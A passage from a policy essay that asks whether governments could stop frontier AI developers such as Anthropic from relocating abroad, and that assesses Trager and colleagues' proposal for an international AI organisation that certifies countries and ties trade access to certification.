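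Anthropic complied and negotiated, so we do not know whether a court would have upheld the order. Courts can limit the government's power over a company, as Judge Lin did within about a month of the refusal. But the company must be able to wait for a ruling, and it may lose, as Anthropic did in Washington.

The government's leniency on chip exports seems to count against Woodruff, because a government that lets American chips go abroad in large numbers might let a company go too. Woodruff replies that chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States and make other countries more reliant on American firms, whereas a developer's departure would do neither. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back. These are good reasons for a president to treat the two cases differently, but whether a president would do so is a prediction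 about politics, which is less certain than the legal part of the argument.

A gradual shift, in which a developer puts each new data centre abroad for ordinary business reasons, would be harder to stop than a sudden move. Lenient chip export rules make such a shift easier, and the government has withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and notes that the company would still depend on American banks and cloud providers.

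Anthropic has already committed some of its future growth to the United States. For example, Cape Fear Advisors list a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Even so, this seems to be the weakest part of Woodruff's case. He shows convincingly that a frontier developer could not leave all at once, but he is much less convincing that it could not reduce its dependence on the United States over ten years.

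Allied governments might also resist American pressure, but Woodruff expects the United States to block moves even to close allies, perhaps by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular services to limit the diplomatic damage. The United States has pressured allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* also called a move to Europe unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

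Politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany responded to the June order by calling for more independence from American AI (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But these countries have little to offer a frontier developer yet. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the European Commission's plan to triple data centre capacity in the EU would take five to seven years. Even then, a company in Europe would probably need American chips and cloud services. For that reason, Toma (2026) argues in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that relocating would not free it from political pressure.

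Woodruff's argument covers only frontier developers in the United States. The start-up Langdock moved its parent company from the US to Germany, but that move is little evidence of how Washington would respond if Anthropic tried to leave. Most other governments have weaker tools. France, for example, could not cut a company off from advanced chips or from most of the world's banks, so it would have much more trouble keeping a developer that wanted to leave.

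### Using the same power for other ends

If the US government can keep frontier developers from leaving, it can impose strict safety rules on them with less fear of driving them abroad. But it can use the same power to back any other demand. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and a company that thought his demand dangerous could not have avoided it by moving abroad. Woodruff also lists democratic backsliding among the reasons a company might want to leave, and the government could block its exit in that case too. He adds that blocking an exit is legally much easier than nationalising a company, which would need Congress's consent.

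The courts disagree about the government's motives in the Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The majority of the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and thought the second label was reasonable.

The motive for the June order is also unclear. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), published two days after the order, the law firm Mishcon de Reya questions whether the order was neutral oversight, given the months of conflict before it. The firm also criticizes Anthropic, which had described its new models as capable of helping attackers and then played down the reported flaw. Some of the commitments the government obtained, such as early access for its testers, may well make future models safer. However, the government obtained them from Anthropic just after forcing the company's newest models off the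 market, and no general law required the same of its competitors.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A company that cannot leave the country has more need of the protection of such a law, under which it would know in advance what it had to do and a court could check whether the government had followed the rules.

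## The proposal to certify countries and make trade depend on it

The US government could probably stop a frontier developer from leaving. Most other governments could not, but a group of governments could make leaving unprofitable. In August 2023, Robert Trager and eleven colleagues, two of them at Microsoft, proposed a way to do this in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the countries that meet them. Certified countries would then restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

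### How certification would work

The IAIO would certify countries, not companies or individual models. To pass, a country would need laws that match the international standards and the capacity to enforce them. The IAIO could not punish anyone, so enforcement would depend on the members' own trade laws.

Members would admit an AI product only if its whole supply chain ran through certified countries. If a manufacturer used AI to develop ordinary goods for sale to members, that AI would also need to have been trained in a certified country. Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

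*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes "basic" from "strong" enforcement. Under basic enforcement, each member decides whether to impose the trade restrictions. Under strong enforcement, a country must write them into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

International agreements are often poorly enforced because punishing a country that breaks the rules means losing trade, and each government would rather leave that to others. If restricting trade with rule-breakers is a condition of certification, a member that drops the restrictions risks losing its own certificate and its trade with the other members. Enforcement would then continue unless governments acted to end it.

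### What a developer would lose by moving

Suppose a developer moves from a member country to an uncertified one to avoid needing a licence for its next model. The new country's lack of a certificate doesn't affect the developer until members apply the import rule, which stops it from selling the new model to customers in any member country. An ordinary market-access rule would let it keep those customers by making the model comply, but this ban applies to any model trained in an uncertified country, however safe the model is.

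A developer that moves to an uncertified country also loses some customers outside the member countries. A carmaker in the developer's new home country could not sell cars to members if it designed their brakes with the developer's model, so it has a reason to use a certified competitor's model.

The chip restriction would work more slowly. The developer would need permission to take its chips along, and it could not buy new ones from members. Any chips it already had abroad would keep working, but the developer would fall behind as competitors bought better ones.

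The developer might then ask one member for an exemption, perhaps in return for a new data centre. Under strong enforcement, a government that agreed would risk losing its own certificate. Exporters in the developer's new home country would press their government to seek certification. If the country were certified, the developer would face the rules it had moved to avoid.

The developer can still sell to most of the world if only a few countries are members, but once enough have joined, the market left to it is too small, as in the last row of the worked example.

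### Licences for models, companies and data centres

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards. A developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, methods and hardware, and either the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model. The developer would need a separate licence for itself, which would depend on its security and past compliance.

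Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. They would have to account for the chips they buy and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers. This would stop developers from renting computing power in whichever member country has the weakest rules.

The proposed model threshold is low. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), twenty times the proposed limit. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the limit, and California's, at 10²⁶, is a hundred times. South Korea uses the same figure as California, but a model there must meet two further conditions, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The IAIO's sketched standard is also stricter than the EU's and California's rules because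 it requires developers to get permission before training.

Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the compute threshold. There is reason to lower it as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, but also to raise it as the frontier advances and a fixed threshold covers more and more models far behind it.

Regulators would also have to check that a developer ran the approved project on the hardware it named. The 2023 report assumes they could. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind depend on tools that are not ready for governments to use, such as chips that measure their own computation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

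### Who would inspect the developers

National regulators would inspect the companies in their own countries, mainly because an international inspectorate could expose secrets. Inspectors who examine how a company trains its models may learn its algorithms, and rival governments could use an international inspectorate to obtain them. Some scholars believe that states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to obtain secrets.

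The IAIO would still need some secret information to write good standards. To set a compute threshold, for example, it has to know how much developers can currently do with a given amount of compute. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, where governments can share intelligence privately with the director general and a few staff. They do not expect this to solve the problem completely.

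Many poorer countries could not afford a regulator with the necessary skills. The IAIO would inspect companies for them on request, and each country would impose any penalties itself. This would cost less than building a new agency, and other countries might trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift, which would be less credible if the sign said that the owner of the house had done them.

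Blix's comparison also counts against the rest of the design. The countries with the most dangerous models would inspect their own most valuable companies, and the IAIO would have to judge those inspections largely from outside. It could assess results and keep a register of chips, but neither would easily expose a regulator that knew about a problem and ignored it.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

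The proposal copies three existing regimes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar airlines from countries that fail from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so a country's airlines can lose access to some of the largest markets if its oversight is poor. ICAO also helps countries improve. After it found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials until the country had resolved the concern.

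The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits countries' compliance with its shipping standards, and other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, checks a country's laws and whether its authorities apply them. It places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

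Shipping is an awkward precedent, because owners still register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly rules. A minimum standard limits how far a country can undercut others, but countries can still compete to offer the weakest rules above that minimum. Officials can also stop ships and aircraft where they arrive, while an AI model can reach its users without passing any official.

Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents as evidence that such regimes work. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over those 75 years. The audits and bans that the IAIO would copy are also much newer than ICAO. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, and ICAO's universal audits began in 1999. A comparison with 1944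 therefore provides very little evidence about whether audits and bans work. Comparing countries' accident rates before and after they failed an assessment would be more useful.

The other figure is that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is better evidence that outside pressure can get governments to change their rules. But it doesn't show whether money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to assess. An IAIO could likewise persuade most countries to license AI developers without anyone knowing whether the models had become safer.

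They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects but that trade and finance treaties did better. This is encouraging, but a treaty about trade is different from a safety treaty that uses trade as a penalty.

### Tracing AI in ordinary goods

A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether its designer used an uncertified AI model. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where auditors follow certified wood through every company that handles it, and to techniques for marking digital files. But a shirt contains no part of the model used to design it, and its designer may have used several. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), which Trager co-authored, lists mapping the AI supply chain among the field's unsolved problems.

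Members could limit the ban to AI products and services, which would be far easier to police. But the developer in the example would then keep the car manufacturer as a customer.

### Open-weight models

The proposal would not work well against open-weight models from uncertified countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in member countries can download them for free, so there is no sale to block, and the copies remain after any ban. Members could regulate how their own companies share models, and licensed data centres would have to report high-risk uses. But running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a user with a modest number of chips could avoid the licensed data centres.

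A developer that gives its models away also loses little from an import ban. The chip restriction would still make its next model harder to train, and that is probably the best the IAIO could do.

### Countries that stay out or leave

The size of the penalty depends on who joins. If the EU and Britain founded the IAIO without the United States, strong enforcement would require them to ban American models and any goods developed using those models. This would hurt them badly, and it is hard to imagine them doing it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that the IAIO could begin with "just a few major players", which seems right only if one of them is the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, concludes that an effective treaty would need both the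 United States and China.

The 2023 report admits that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. It suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to negotiate, but it gives neither a reason to restrain its own developers while it fears that the other will pull ahead. Anton Leicht, a sceptic discussed in the survey of twenty middle powers, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that regards control over domestic AI development as strategically essential.

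A large member could also leave later. Trager and colleagues concede that this might set off a cascade that reduces strong enforcement to basic enforcement or ends the agreement altogether.

Starting small also creates a legitimacy problem, because outsiders may see the standards as protection for the founders' companies. The report proposes board seats for countries without frontier developers and for civil society. It also considers whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, a public-private partnership or an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. Under any of these arrangements, the founding countries would still write the first standards. Eleven non-member countries took part in negotiating the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

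### Trade law and military AI

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between trading partners but allow measures that protect life, health or essential security. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the IAIO's restrictions would qualify. A restriction may have to pass a "necessity test" based on how important its goal is, how much it contributes to that goal, how much trade it blocks and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. They think the IAIO's restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI.

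The weakest point seems to be that a milder measure is available, since an importing country could test a foreign model itself instead of banning everything trained in an uncertified country. A developer that could show its model was safe would have a strong complaint. The appendix also relies on WTO rules that favour international standards. But those rules count a standards body as international only if it is open to all WTO members, so a closed group's standards would not qualify.

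The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues leave it out because arms control is slow and private companies lead the field. The exemption makes an agreement easier to reach but may let a developer do its riskiest work for a defence ministry without a licence. Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe convention also contain exemptions for defence.

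### A club or an inspectorate

Trager and colleagues regard a club of aligned countries as the closest alternative. Its members would trust each other with technical information and could agree quickly, but other countries would have less reason to respect its standards. In practice the difference may be small, because an IAIO that began with a few countries would be a club until others joined.

An inspectorate like the IAEA would send its own staff into companies, so it would not have to trust governments to be tough on their own companies. It would refer violations to the UN Security Council, but Trager and colleagues object that the Council is highly politicised and too slow for AI. The nuclear precedent is also of limited help, because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, while an AI inspectorate would have to begin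 with the leading powers.

An earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), proposed an organisation with the same initials and favoured giving it the power to make and enforce binding laws, but predicted that governments would be reluctant. Trager and colleagues avoid that obstacle by leaving enforcement to national law.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, with advanced chip imports limited to countries whose rules are certified. This would avoid the need to trace whether AI was used to make ordinary goods, such as shirts. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with less compute or across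 many scattered sites. Still, the IAIO proposal also includes a chip restriction, and that looks like its most practical part.

### What exists in late 2026

No government has founded an IAIO. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the structure within six months. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, but three years later governments have not agreed on a structure.

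In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that sorted countries into three groups for trade in advanced chips. Close allies could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and the rule largely shut out countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The groups mainly reflected alliances and security concerns, so a country could not have joined the top one by passing a strict AI law. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements took effect, which shows how easily a new government can undo a scheme that depends on one country.

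Existing international agreements have much less force than the IAIO would need. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the G20 and UNESCO texts on AI impose no legal duties. The Council of Europe convention, signed by eighteen countries and the EU, would be the first binding AI treaty once ratified, but it concentrates on democracy and the rule of law. International networks already help countries recognise each other's certificates for other products, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that these networks still have to be extended to AI.

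The tests regulators would rely on are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

The biggest gap may be in national law. In the survey of twenty middle powers, only 22 per cent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. None outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Eleven had a safety institute or similar body, but none of these bodies had enforcement powers. Very few of these countries could meet the licensing standard that Trager and colleagues sketched. The founders of an IAIO would therefore have to choose between a weak standard that many countries could meet and a strict one that would cut them off from most of their trading partners.
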